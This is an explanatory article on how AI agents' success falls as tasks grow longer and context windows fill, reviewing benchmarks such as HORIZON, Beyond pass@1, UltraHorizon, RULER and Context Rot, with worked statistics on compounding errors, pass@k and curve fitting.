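# Measuring how AI agents' performance declines over long tasks and filling context windows

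## Agents, context windows and the ways a task can be long

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that repeatedly acts through software tools and receives the results until it produces a final answer. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". People use them to repair software, fill in web forms, query databases and analyse data. Agents tend to do worse as a task needs more steps and as more text builds up in the model's input. Researchers try to measure both declines because an agent that nearly always finishes a ten-minute job may still be useless for a job that takes a week. The measurements depend heavily on how researchers define "long" and "success".

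### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, turns it into an agent. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into a prompt. This text becomes a sequence of tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. The model then generates more tokens, which form either an answer for the user or a request for a tool, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model replies to the user without requesting another tool.

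Each query to the model is self-contained, so the prompt has to carry the whole history of the job. As Bolin points out, every old prompt is an exact prefix of the next one. The complete record of actions and results is the agent's trajectory. (OpenAI counts everything from the user's request to the final answer as one "turn", which may contain hundreds of tool calls, while some researchers use the word for a single exchange with the model.)

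The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output combined, that a model can handle in one query. OpenAI's documentation for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text. Context fill is the share of the window in use at a given moment, and saturation means a fill near 100%.

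Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, follows a small bug fix from start to finish. Users of a website get an error after the site renews their login credentials, and the agent has to find out why.

| Event | Tokens added | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harness loads instructions, notes and tool names | 7,850 | 7,850 |
| User describes the fault | 45 | 7,895 |
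| Agent reads the main login file | 2,400 | 10,295 |
| Agent reads three more files; harness loads two sets of project rules | 5,170 | 15,465 |
| Agent searches the code for one term | 600 | 16,065 |
| Agent explains the fault | 800 | 16,865 |
| Agent corrects the code and adds a test; a formatting tool reports back | 1,220 | 18,085 |
| Agent runs the tests | 1,200 | 19,285 |
| Agent sums up for the user | 400 | 19,685 |

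Anthropic calls these counts representative, so they illustrate a session rather than measure one. After eight tool actions, the context holds about 19,700 tokens, which is 10% of a 200,000-token window and 2% of a million-token one. The user typed 45 of those tokens. Reading four files accounted for more than half of the tokens added during the work. The correction took 400 tokens, a sixth as many as reading the file that needed it. How fast a context fills therefore depends more on what the agent reads than on how many actions it takes.

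The context can also shrink. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the Claude interface drops the reasoning from earlier turns once the user sends a new request, so an agent may have generated far more tokens than its context holds. Harnesses also use compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary when the window is nearly full.

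### Four measures of length

There are several ways to measure the length of the login repair. It took eight actions and left 19,700 tokens in the context, which can also be expressed as a context fill. Its length can also be measured by how many minutes a skilled programmer would need, or by the smallest number of actions that would have been enough.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest effective actions an optimal policy needs to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes at least eight actions, including searching, filtering by price, sorting by rating and checking out. The intrinsic horizon stays at eight however many attempts an agent makes. Researchers can establish the number from expert demonstrations, a program that solves the task optimally or a formal specification.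 Wang and colleagues built the HORIZON benchmark on this definition, which is meant to separate a task's difficulty from an agent's inefficiency. They consider a simple task short even if an agent spends 50 actions repeatedly failing at it.

Some invented numbers illustrate that case. An agent has to install a missing program, but the command fails because the agent lacks a permission, and the agent repeats it fifty times. If every error message adds 800 tokens, the agent ends with fifty actions and 40,000 tokens of context, a fifth of a 200,000-token window. The intrinsic horizon is perhaps two actions, one to obtain the permission and one to run the command, and a technician would finish in a couple of minutes. In the opposite case, an agent opens a 500-page contract to look up one date and fills the same window with a single action. Delegation also separates the measures, because it increases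 the number of actions while adding little to the main context. Later in Anthropic's example session, the agent hands some research to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window. The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and sends back 420.

Human time is now the most widely quoted of these measures, and it gives very different tasks a common unit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used it to define the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an agent is predicted to complete with 50% probability. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, notes that human time cannot capture everything, since AI systems fail some puzzles about space and physics that people solve in seconds, and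 quickly finish rote mathematics that takes people a very long time.

The choice of length measure matters when plotting success against length. If the horizontal axis shows actions taken, the curve slopes downwards even if length does no harm, because stuck agents keep trying and failed runs therefore tend to be long. Intrinsic horizon and human time avoid this problem because neither changes with what the agent does. Both also have drawbacks. The intrinsic horizon of the login repair depends on what information the optimal policy starts with. If that includes the fault's location, an edit and a test run may be enough. Otherwise, some of the file reading is also necessary. The intrinsic horizon depends on the tools too, since one typed command can replace a dozen mouse clicks.

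### Measures of success

A task is scored as a success or a failure; for example, a project's tests can check whether a login works. A pass rate therefore treats an agent that completed nine of ten subtasks the same as one that completed none. Measures of partial progress distinguish the two. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which compares ten models over 23,392 runs, includes the share of runs that end before the agent completes the first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, that share was 1% on short tasks and 25% on the longest. Errors that accumulate across subtasks cannot explain a run that never completes one, so the long tasks must have differed in some other way, possibly just by being harder at the start.

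Accuracy per step is a more detailed measure, but it requires a right answer for every step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) met this requirement with an almost trivial task. It gave models a dictionary that assigns a whole number to each of a set of common words, then named one word after another and asked for the running total. A step counts as correct if the model updates the total correctly, even when the total it started from was already wrong, so an early mistake doesn't lower the score for later steps. Task accuracy, by contrast, is the share of runs without any mistake up to a given step.

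Real work seldom comes with such an answer key. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) scores each step of a tool-using agent as +1, 0 or −1. A search that the task requires earns +1, acceptable exploration earns 0 and a redundant attempt earns −1. When language models do the scoring, one of the mistakes they make is confusing exploration with redundancy. This is unsurprising, because whether opening a file was exploration or waste often becomes clear only afterwards.

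The same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on another, so two further measures cover repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k. An agent with p = 0.7 has a pass@4 of 99% and a pass^4 of 24%. Pass@k is relevant when someone can check the results and keep a good one, and pass^k is relevant when every run has consequences.

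To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task more than k times and calculate the fraction of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the usual formula, which divides the number of ways to choose k runs from the y successes by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. Six successes in eight runs give 15 successful pairs out of 28, so pass^2 is about 54%. Repeated runs can also distinguish between two agents that each succeed in half of all runs. An agent that solves every task half the time is unreliable, and its pass^2 is 25%. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^2 of 50%, because it is perfectly reliable on the tasks it can solve.

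### The geometric baseline

What decline should one expect from length alone? Suppose a task needs H steps, the agent gets each of them right with probability r, the steps are independent of one another, and any mistake ruins the whole task. The agent completes the first step with probability r, the first two with probability r × r, and all of them with probability

success = r^H.

Here r is the agent's per-step reliability, and the resulting fall in success is geometric decay. The length at which success drops to one half follows from setting r^H = 0.5 and taking logarithms, H ln r = ln 0.5, so that

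half-length = ln 0.5 / ln r.

| Per-step reliability | Success at 100 steps | Half-length in steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 0.003% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 |
| 0.995 | 61% | 138 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails most 100-step tasks. Raising its per-step accuracy, r, from 0.99 to 0.995 would hardly show in a test of single steps, but it halves the error rate and so doubles the half-length. Sinha and colleagues derive the same relation for any required success rate s, where the length is ln s / ln r, and conclude that large gains in the length of task a model can complete may appear as only modest gains on short tests. The formula also shows that this length falls sharply as the required success rate rises. With r = 0.99, an agent can complete 69 steps at a 50% success rate, but only about 10 at 90%.

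Ord applied the same reasoning to minutes of human time instead of steps. If the chance of failing in the next minute stays constant, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord now thinks that the hazard, the chance of failing at the next moment given no failure so far, probably declines as a task goes on.

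Agents routinely violate the baseline's assumptions. They run tests, see error messages and repair their own mistakes, so a wrong step need not be fatal. Errors can also come in clusters. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In *Beyond pass@1*, Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the baseline predicts 0.758^4, or 33%, but the model solved only 22.2%. The average over all ten models, however, fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, and the fourth power of 76.3% is only 34%, so most of the models probably did better than the baseline.

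### Compounding and degradation

Agents can succeed less often on longer tasks for two reasons. In compounding, the agent is as good at the last step as at the first, and longer tasks fail more often only because they have more steps at which it can fail. In degradation proper, the agent's per-step success rate, r, declines as the run goes on. Much of the research on long-running agents is aimed at distinguishing the two.

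Two hypothetical agents show why it matters whether an agent's error rate rises during a task. Agent A makes an error in 1% of steps throughout. Agent B starts with an error rate of 0.1%, which rises steadily to 1.9% at step 100. Both complete 37% of 100-step tasks, so a test at that length alone could not distinguish them. At 50 steps, A succeeds 61% of the time and B 76%. At 200 steps, A succeeds 13% of the time and B about 2%, if B's error rate keeps rising at the same pace. Splitting the 100-step task into two fresh 50-step runs with a perfect handover raises B's success rate from 37% to 58% but leaves A's unchanged.

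There is evidence that degradation is real. Every step in the running-total experiment was equally hard, so the decline can't be explained by later steps being more difficult, as they may well be in real projects. All but the two smallest models were close to perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, working without intermediate reasoning, got through 15 steps without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. If accuracy per step were constant, it would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that result, and Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as the run went on.

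In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly older models on four synthetic tasks. A geometric curve fitted success better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, which looks like the compounding of a constant chance of error at each step. But in the long runs, mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, so a geometric curve can evidently fit success rates reasonably well even when reliability per step declines. Mittal also found that agents rarely recover from an error. In a task such as keeping account balances, one wrong figure carries forward, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from old mistakes that persist rather than new ones.

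## How success falls as the number of steps grows

To measure how task length affects an agent's performance, researchers need tasks that differ in little besides length. Everyday tasks usually differ in other ways too. A job that takes a programmer four hours usually involves a larger program and vaguer instructions than a ten-minute job, so an agent may fail it for reasons unrelated to the number of steps. One remedy is to lengthen a short task that the agent can already do.

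### Lengthening a task by design

Wang and colleagues built HORIZON this way, using two methods. The first, depth extension, inserts steps that even a perfect agent cannot skip. For example, if the original task is to make a log file writable, the longer version also requires the agent to first make the file read-only and verify that it did. An extension typically adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task, or two or three filtering operations to a database query. A task with an intrinsic horizon of H actions then needs H + Δ(s) actions, where Δ(s) grows with the extension level s.

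Breadth extension joins several independent short tasks into one job. The job's intrinsic horizon is the sum of the tasks' horizons plus an overhead for switching between tasks and checking that one has not undone another. For example, a robot that has just stacked two cubes may have to confirm that it didn't knock over a cylinder in the process.

The benchmark covers four domains. The web tasks come from WebArena, a collection of simulated websites, and the operating-system tasks from AgentBench, an older benchmark. The database tasks use MAC-SQL, a program in which a language model splits a question into parts and writes a query for each. The robot tasks take place in a simulator with two arms and three coloured cubes. GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, both from 2025, produced 3,132 trajectories on more than 700 tasks.

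Two features of this design affect the curves. First, for the web and operating-system tasks, Wang and colleagues kept only base tasks that GPT-5-mini solved in a baseline run. This shows that the tasks are solvable, but a task the model solves 70% of the time can pass the filter by luck, so some failures on its longer versions have nothing to do with the added steps. Second, the horizontal axis shows s, not the number of actions. One extension may add a single action in one domain and several in another, so a sudden drop may just mean that an extension added a lot of work.

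### Where success breaks

Agents' performance on web tasks collapses after very few extensions. On operating-system and database tasks, their success rate stays moderate until later levels and then drops sharply. The robot tasks show the steepest early fall.

| Robot tasks | Shortest | Second level | Third level | Longest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 92.6% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 96.3% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 3.7% |

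Compounding alone can't account for this. If the second level joins two base tasks, constant reliability would give GPT-5-mini a success rate of 0.926², or 86%, but its actual rate was 41%. One published failure suggests a reason. The model moves an arm to a second cube while the gripper still holds the first, then tries to grasp again. That mistake is impossible in a task with one cube, so joining tasks created a new difficulty as well as adding steps. The model also writes its whole plan before the robot moves, so it cannot notice a failed grasp and try again. The results therefore apply more to planning without feedback than to an agent loop.

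The numbers are also small. All eight percentages are multiples of 1/27, which fits nine tasks attempted three times each.

Wang and colleagues observe that, outside the robot tasks, the difference between the two models shrinks once tasks are long. They take this to suggest that better base models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. This is weak evidence, because the difference would shrink as both success rates approached zero even if a better model helped a great deal. At 100 steps, a model with a per-step reliability of 0.99 succeeds 37% of the time and one with 0.98 succeeds 13% of the time, a gap of 23 points. At 400 steps the rates are 1.8% and 0.03%, a gap of less than 2 points, but the better model succeeds 58 times as often and can still complete tasks twice as long at any required success rate.

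### Why the runs fail

HORIZON also sorts failed trajectories into seven categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A page loads slowly and the agent acts on the wrong user's profile |
| Instruction | Asked for a bowl of a different colour, the agent picks the matching one |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every database table has a creation date |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before the data transfer has finished |
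| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent proposes a change to payment tables after an order never to touch them, although the order is still in its context |
| History error accumulation | An early table lacks a filter, and every later analysis reuses it |
| Memory limitation | Figures that the agent needs have dropped out of the context window |

A language model assigns the categories because there are thousands of long trajectories, too many to read by hand. Wang and colleagues checked its labels using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. If two people agree on 80% of cases where chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. On 40 failed trajectories, kappa was 0.61 between two human experts and 0.84 between the model and one human. The model evidently learned one person's reading of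 the categories well, but that reading is open to dispute. A category behind 2% of failures would appear only about once in 40 trajectories, so the sample is too small to check rare categories.

The distinctions between these categories are fine. In one trajectory, the agent finds the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, but opens the video-games page instead of reporting it, and eventually runs out of steps. Wang and colleagues classify this as history error accumulation. In another, the agent finds the same total, goes to the same page and then looks for the order again. They attribute this failure to lost memory.

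Planning errors were the most common cause of failure for both models, accounting for 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude-4-Sonnet's. They made up 95% of failures in the robot tasks but 37% in the operating-system tasks. Memory limitations caused 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2% of Claude-4-Sonnet's. Claude-4-Sonnet more often failed because of the environment (33%) or a misread instruction (17%). One chart labels the models GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its counts match those for the newer pair.

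According to Wang and colleagues, planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks grow longer. They break the failures down by domain and by model but not by length, so the claim rests on their description of the trajectories. History error accumulation, the category closest to compounding, accounts for 0.1% of operating-system failures and none elsewhere. The labelling procedure may explain this, because the rule given for their worked examples is to find the moment when the run went wrong and consider environment, instruction and false assumption before any history-related category. An early mistake that does its damage thirty steps later can easily be labelled as something else.

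### Ten models and four lengths of task

*Beyond pass@1* compares different tasks of varying length instead of lengthening the same ones. It sorts 396 tasks into four groups by how long they would take a person, each with 33 tasks in software, 33 in web research and 33 in document processing. Ten open-weight models attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses. In the plainer harness, mean success was 76.3% for tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% for five to thirty minutes, 50.5% for thirty minutes to two hours, and 52.1% for longer tasks.

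The paper's central claim is that success declines faster than geometric decay predicts. To test this, it treats the five-to-thirty-minute tasks as twice as long as the shortest ones and the half-hour-to-two-hour tasks as four times as long. Each model's predicted success rate is therefore its rate on the shortest tasks, squared for the five-to-thirty-minute tasks and raised to the fourth power for the longer ones. The assumed ratios roughly fit the paper's software examples, in which fixing a small indexing bug takes four to six actions, fixing a wasteful database query takes eight to fifteen, and adding login tokens to a web application takes fifteen to twenty-five.

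The table shows all ten models' success rates on the shortest tasks, raised to the fourth power. The ranges come from raising both ends of each rate's published 95% interval to the same power.

| Model | Up to 5 minutes | Predicted, 30–120 minutes | Observed, 30–120 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81% (68–96%) | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 78% (64–94%) | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 78% (64–94%) | 81.8% |
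| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74% (59–92%) | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 43% (29–61%) | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33% (20–51%) | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31% (19–48%) | 37.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 30% (19–45%) | 62.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8% (4–16%) | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% (0.1–1%) | 2.0% |

Eight of the ten models did better than geometric decay predicts. *Beyond pass@1* offers Qwen3 30B as evidence of a faster decline, but its result lies within the predicted range, which is wide because raising an uncertain number to the fourth power makes it far more uncertain. Only Mistral 24B clearly departed from the prediction, doing much better.

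The results for the five-to-thirty-minute tasks fit the claim better. Six models scored below the squared prediction, one of them by a fraction of a point. Mistral Nemo solved 12.1% of these tasks against a prediction of 19–40%, a shortfall too large to blame on chance. But it also solved 12.1% of the half-hour-to-two-hour tasks, and a decline that speeds up with length would not level off like that. A jump in difficulty after the easiest tasks would explain the pattern better.

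The groups also require different amounts of work from an agent. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, about as many as the short bug fix. The paper's partial score, a weighted share of completed subtasks, differs across the three kinds of task.

| Mean partial score | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
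| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Software scores keep falling in the longest group, but web research and document processing recover slightly, which is why overall success rises from 50.5% to 52.1%. This small rise depends on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, which went from 37.4% to 54.5%. Without it, the mean would not have changed. On tasks of more than half an hour, the same model completes 68% in web research and 12% in software, so its average depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

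Part of the decline may come from the harness. To control costs, it stops a run after a fixed number of steps or 120,000 input tokens, and it aborts runs that repeat the same action. If the resent history counts toward the token limit at every step, an agent whose prompts average 4,000 tokens would reach the limit in 30 steps. These limits rarely affect a five-step task, but they can end a long one that was going well.

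### How averages mislead

A success rate averaged over different kinds of tasks gives the wrong prediction for longer tasks, even with perfect data. Suppose an agent has a constant per-step reliability of 0.99 on half of its tasks and 0.90 on the other half.

| Steps | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Extrapolated from 63% at 10 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 63% | 63% |
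| 20 | 82% | 12% | 47% | 39% |
| 40 | 67% | 1.5% | 34% | 15% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% | 18% | 0.9% |

The average reliability per step implied by these results rises from 95.4% over the first ten steps to 98.0% between steps 10 and 40, and to 99.0% between steps 40 and 100. It rises even though the agent did not improve, because runs on hard tasks failed early and easy tasks made up a growing share of the remaining runs.

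For the ten models, raising their mean success on the shortest tasks to the fourth power predicts 34%, but the observed figure is 50.5%. Taking the fourth power for each model and then averaging gives 46%, so averaging across models first accounts for about 70% of the gap. Each model's score is itself an average over 99 tasks of varying difficulty, and correcting for that would raise the prediction further.

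Averaging therefore makes a decline look gentler than it is for any single task. An agent whose reliability falls during a run can produce a pooled curve that looks geometric, which may partly explain why Mittal found geometric curves alongside falling accuracy per step. The safest remedy is to compare longer and shorter versions of the same task, and to fit a separate curve for each task or at least each kind of task. Researchers can also fit a model in which r varies between tasks and estimate how much it varies.

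The same reasoning undermines the explanation for the faster decline reported in *Beyond pass@1*. *Beyond pass@1* argues that errors cluster because a confused agent tends to stay confused, and it derives a formula in which clustering makes success on long tasks less likely. But when a single mistake ruins a task, clustering makes success more likely. An agent that makes no errors in nine runs out of ten and errs in 10% of steps in the tenth has an overall error rate of 1%. If those errors were spread evenly over all runs, 37% of 100-step runs would be free of mistakes, but with the errors concentrated in a few runs, 90% are. Persistent confusion lowers success when agents can normally repair their mistakes, because it stops them from doing so. Success falls faster than geometrically only if something like this happens, later steps are harder, or the error rate rises as the run goes on.

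### Fitting a curve and choosing the number of runs

Researchers usually compare three shapes of decline. Under geometric decay, each step multiplies the success rate by the same factor r, so its logarithm falls in a straight line with slope ln r. Under linear decline, the success rate falls by the same number of percentage points with every step. In a cliff, the success rate stays near its starting level until a critical length, then drops sharply.

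Researchers can't distinguish these shapes using only short tasks. Suppose an agent completes 90% of 5-step tasks and 81% of 10-step tasks. A geometric curve through both points predicts 43% at 40 steps and a straight line predicts 27%, while a sudden drop could come at any length beyond 10 steps. The test has to include tasks long enough that the agent often fails.

To choose between curves, Mittal uses the Akaike information criterion, which favours curves that make the observed results more probable and penalises each adjustable parameter. Where the geometric curve did not rank first, the cliff curve did. The criterion only ranks the three curves, so the best one can still fit badly. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, conclude from 27 papers that failure compounds non-linearly with task length, and Wang and colleagues also call the decline in HORIZON non-linear.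 Geometric decay with a constant error rate is already non-linear, so neither finding is evidence of degradation.

The number of runs needed for each point depends on the acceptable margin of error, which is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) for a success rate p and n independent runs. Near 50%, 27 runs give a margin of 19 percentage points, 100 runs give 10 and 400 runs give 5. The formula becomes unreliable close to 0% or 100%. For two successes in 27 runs, it gives an interval that starts below zero, while the Wilson interval, which Mittal uses, runs from 2% to 23%.

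The number of runs needed also depends on the size of the difference being tested. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an experimenter needs about 35 runs to distinguish the 34% in the averaging example from the extrapolated 15%, and about 6,000 to distinguish Qwen3 32B's 44.4% from its predicted 42.6%. Repeated runs of one task provide less information than runs of different tasks, because an agent tends to get the same task right or wrong each time. The intervals in *Beyond pass@1* reflect this, with the width one would expect from 99 independent tasks even though each figure is based on about 297 runs.

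### Runs of several hundred actions

Most of the tasks so far need a few dozen actions at most. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) tests much longer runs, in which an agent has to discover hidden rules by experiment. In one environment, the agent walks around a ten-by-ten grid and works out what each of five letters does to its score or energy. In another, it feeds in letter sequences and infers five transformations from the output. In the third, a genetics environment, it cross-breeds alien organisms with three sets of genes. A language model then grades the agent's description of the rules. Standard runs average more than 60 tool calls and 35,000 tokens. With the largest step budgets in the genetics environment, GLM-4.5 averaged between 352 and 433 tool calls and about 209,000 tokens.

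To separate length from difficulty, Luo and colleagues varied the number of hidden rules in the grid and set no limit on how long GLM-4.5 could explore.

| Hidden rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Score, % of maximum | 34.4 | 14.1 | 9.4 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Points earned, at 20 per rule | 6.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

They conclude that length could be the main obstacle, more than the difficulty of any individual rule. The points in the bottom row, which are calculated from the percentages, suggest a different reading. From two rules to five, the agent earned the same 5.6 points, and its percentage fell only because the maximum grew. It found on average a little over a quarter of a rule per run, regardless of how many were hidden. It failed most of the time even with a single hidden rule, so finding a rule was a serious obstacle even without added length.

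The result is still informative because compounding can't explain it. Each rule earns separate credit, so an agent with a constant 34% chance of finding each one would score 34% regardless of the number of rules. GLM-4.5 may have failed to find more rules because it stopped searching too early. Its tool calls rose from 46 with one rule to 87 with four, but only to 88 with five. Other models also stopped early when allowed to. DeepSeek-V3 went from 71 tool calls to 12 in the genetics environment, and its score improved slightly.

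Forcing the agent to continue helped little. Luo and colleagues gave GLM-4.5 budgets of 25 to 150 steps, with 32 runs for each setting. Its score in the grid peaked at 7.3 out of 100 with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150, which they attribute to the agent being overwhelmed by information. Over 32 runs, that difference is little more than one correctly identified rule. In the genetics environment, the shortest budget gave the best score. Scores this close to zero show that these 2025 models were poor at open-ended discovery, but they leave little room to measure a decline. The longest runs also exceeded the 128,000-token context limit, and the harness discarded the oldest messages once there were more than 200. More steps therefore meant both more text and the loss of earlier results, either of which could have lowered the scores.

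## How performance falls as the context fills

To separate the effects of more text and more steps, researchers can take a task that a model solves in a short prompt and add padding, text that lengthens the prompt without changing the answer. Most of these experiments send the model a single query instead of running it in an agent loop, so they are easier to control but less like an agent's work.

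### Padding a fixed task

Padding can be blank spaces, irrelevant text or misleading text. Many experimenters use the essays of the investor Paul Graham as irrelevant padding. Misleading sentences, which researchers usually call distractors, resemble the answer but are wrong. If the question asks for the best writing advice someone got from a college classmate, a distractor might give the advice of a college professor. Padding can also create work for the model. In one test, a model has to follow changes to a list in a computer program. Added operations that cancel each other out lower its score more than added print commands, although neither changes the final list.

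Experimenters also choose whether to put the facts the model needs at the start, somewhere in the middle or right before the question. They must choose a unit of length too, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) therefore measures length in characters, from 10,000 to a million. It also requires the model to cite the sentence that supports its answer, which helps show whether the model used the text or guessed. The same padding method can test whether a model still refuses harmful requests in a long context.

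### From needles to effective context length

The best-known padded test is the needle in a haystack, in which the experimenter hides one sentence, the needle, in a long document and asks the model about it. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) showed that the needle's position matters. One of its experiments varied the position of the document containing the answer among other documents, and another asked for one entry in a long list of keys and values. According to the summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), accuracy was lowest when the needed information was in the middle and higher when it was near the beginning or end. *HELMET* (2024) found a different pattern when it tested six positions in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models did best when the information was near the end, and they often did better when it was in the middle than when it was at the start.

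Later models got nearly perfect scores on the basic needle test, but its question usually repeats words from the needle, so the model only has to find matching words. NoLiMa, a test from 2025, removes most of this overlap. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is a statement that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model can recognise the needle only if it knows that the opera house is in Dresden.

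*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) added other kinds of tasks. Its 13 tasks include finding one needle among similar ones, tracing which variables share a value and listing the most common words in a text. It tested 17 models with 500 examples per task at each of six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Almost all the models did nearly perfectly on the basic needle test, but their scores on the other tasks fell sharply with length. All of them had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only half performed satisfactorily at that length. Some of this decline occurred because the tasks themselves get harder in longer texts, as in the common-words task, where the number of uncommon words grows with the length of the text.

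Hsieh and colleagues count a model's performance as satisfactory at a given length if its average score exceeds that of Llama2-7B, an older model, at 4,000 tokens. A model's effective context length is the longest tested length at which it meets this standard. This measure mixes general ability with tolerance for length. If the threshold were 85%, a model that fell from 98% at 4,000 tokens to 86% at 128,000 would have an effective length of 128,000 tokens, while a model that scored 84% at every length would have none.

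*100-LongBench* (2025) proposes a relative measure instead. It first averages a model's scores on short texts, for example at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, to get its base ability. The result at a longer length l is then

LC(l) = (score at l − base ability) / base ability.

By this measure, the first model loses about 12% and the second loses nothing. Neither number is enough on its own to judge a model, since one that performs badly at every length also loses nothing.

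### Context Rot

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Performance fell as the input got longer in every experiment. The main series used eight input lengths and eleven needle positions. All three researchers work for Chroma, whose business is retrieval for AI applications and which therefore benefits if long prompts work badly, though it published the code for the experiments.

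In the first experiment, Hong and colleagues varied how closely the needle resembled the question. They wrote eight needles for each question and measured their similarity to it with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In short contexts, the better models found even the dissimilar needles, but as the context grew, scores fell faster on dissimilar needles than on similar ones. The needles and questions were paired the same way at every length, so the difficulty of the pairs alone can't explain the fall. The needle's position made no notable difference in this test.

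Distractors had a larger effect in longer contexts. A single distractor lowered performance and four lowered it further, though some did much more harm than others. Claude models tended to say they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. *UNREAL* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which the right passage was always in the context. Passages returned by a search did more harm than the same number of random passages, and the gap widened as the amount of text grew. This matters for agents because their contexts tend to contain related material, such as several versions of the same file or the output of failed attempts at the same command.

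All 18 models found the needle more easily when Hong and colleagues shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order. This was unexpected, because a needle should stand out more in a coherent essay, where it interrupts the argument. Both versions contain the same sentences, so the number of tokens cannot account for the difference.

Two further experiments went beyond needle tests. In one, Hong and colleagues used 306 questions about earlier conversations from LongMemEval, a test of chat assistants' memory. The models answered each question twice, once with the whole chat history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. They did significantly better with the short version, even when they could reason before answering. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the full history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting,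 although it did. But the short version also removes the need to search for the relevant parts, so the comparison measures the combined effect of searching and length.

In the other experiment, models had to copy a series in which one word was repeated 25 to 10,000 times, with a single different word among the repetitions. All models became less accurate as the series grew longer, and some produced text unrelated to the task. Gemini models began to insert random words at around 500 to 750 words. Because the output grows with the input, a longer series also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. The drop in accuracy could therefore come from compounding or from an effect of the context.

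### Losses despite perfect recall

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) designed the experiments in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* to rule out the possibility that models fail in long contexts simply because they don't find the relevant facts. They split short problems into evidence and a question, put the evidence at the start and the question at the end, and filled the space between with Paul Graham's essays. The problems covered school mathematics, general knowledge and programming, along with a simple task called VarSum, in which the model sees the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them.

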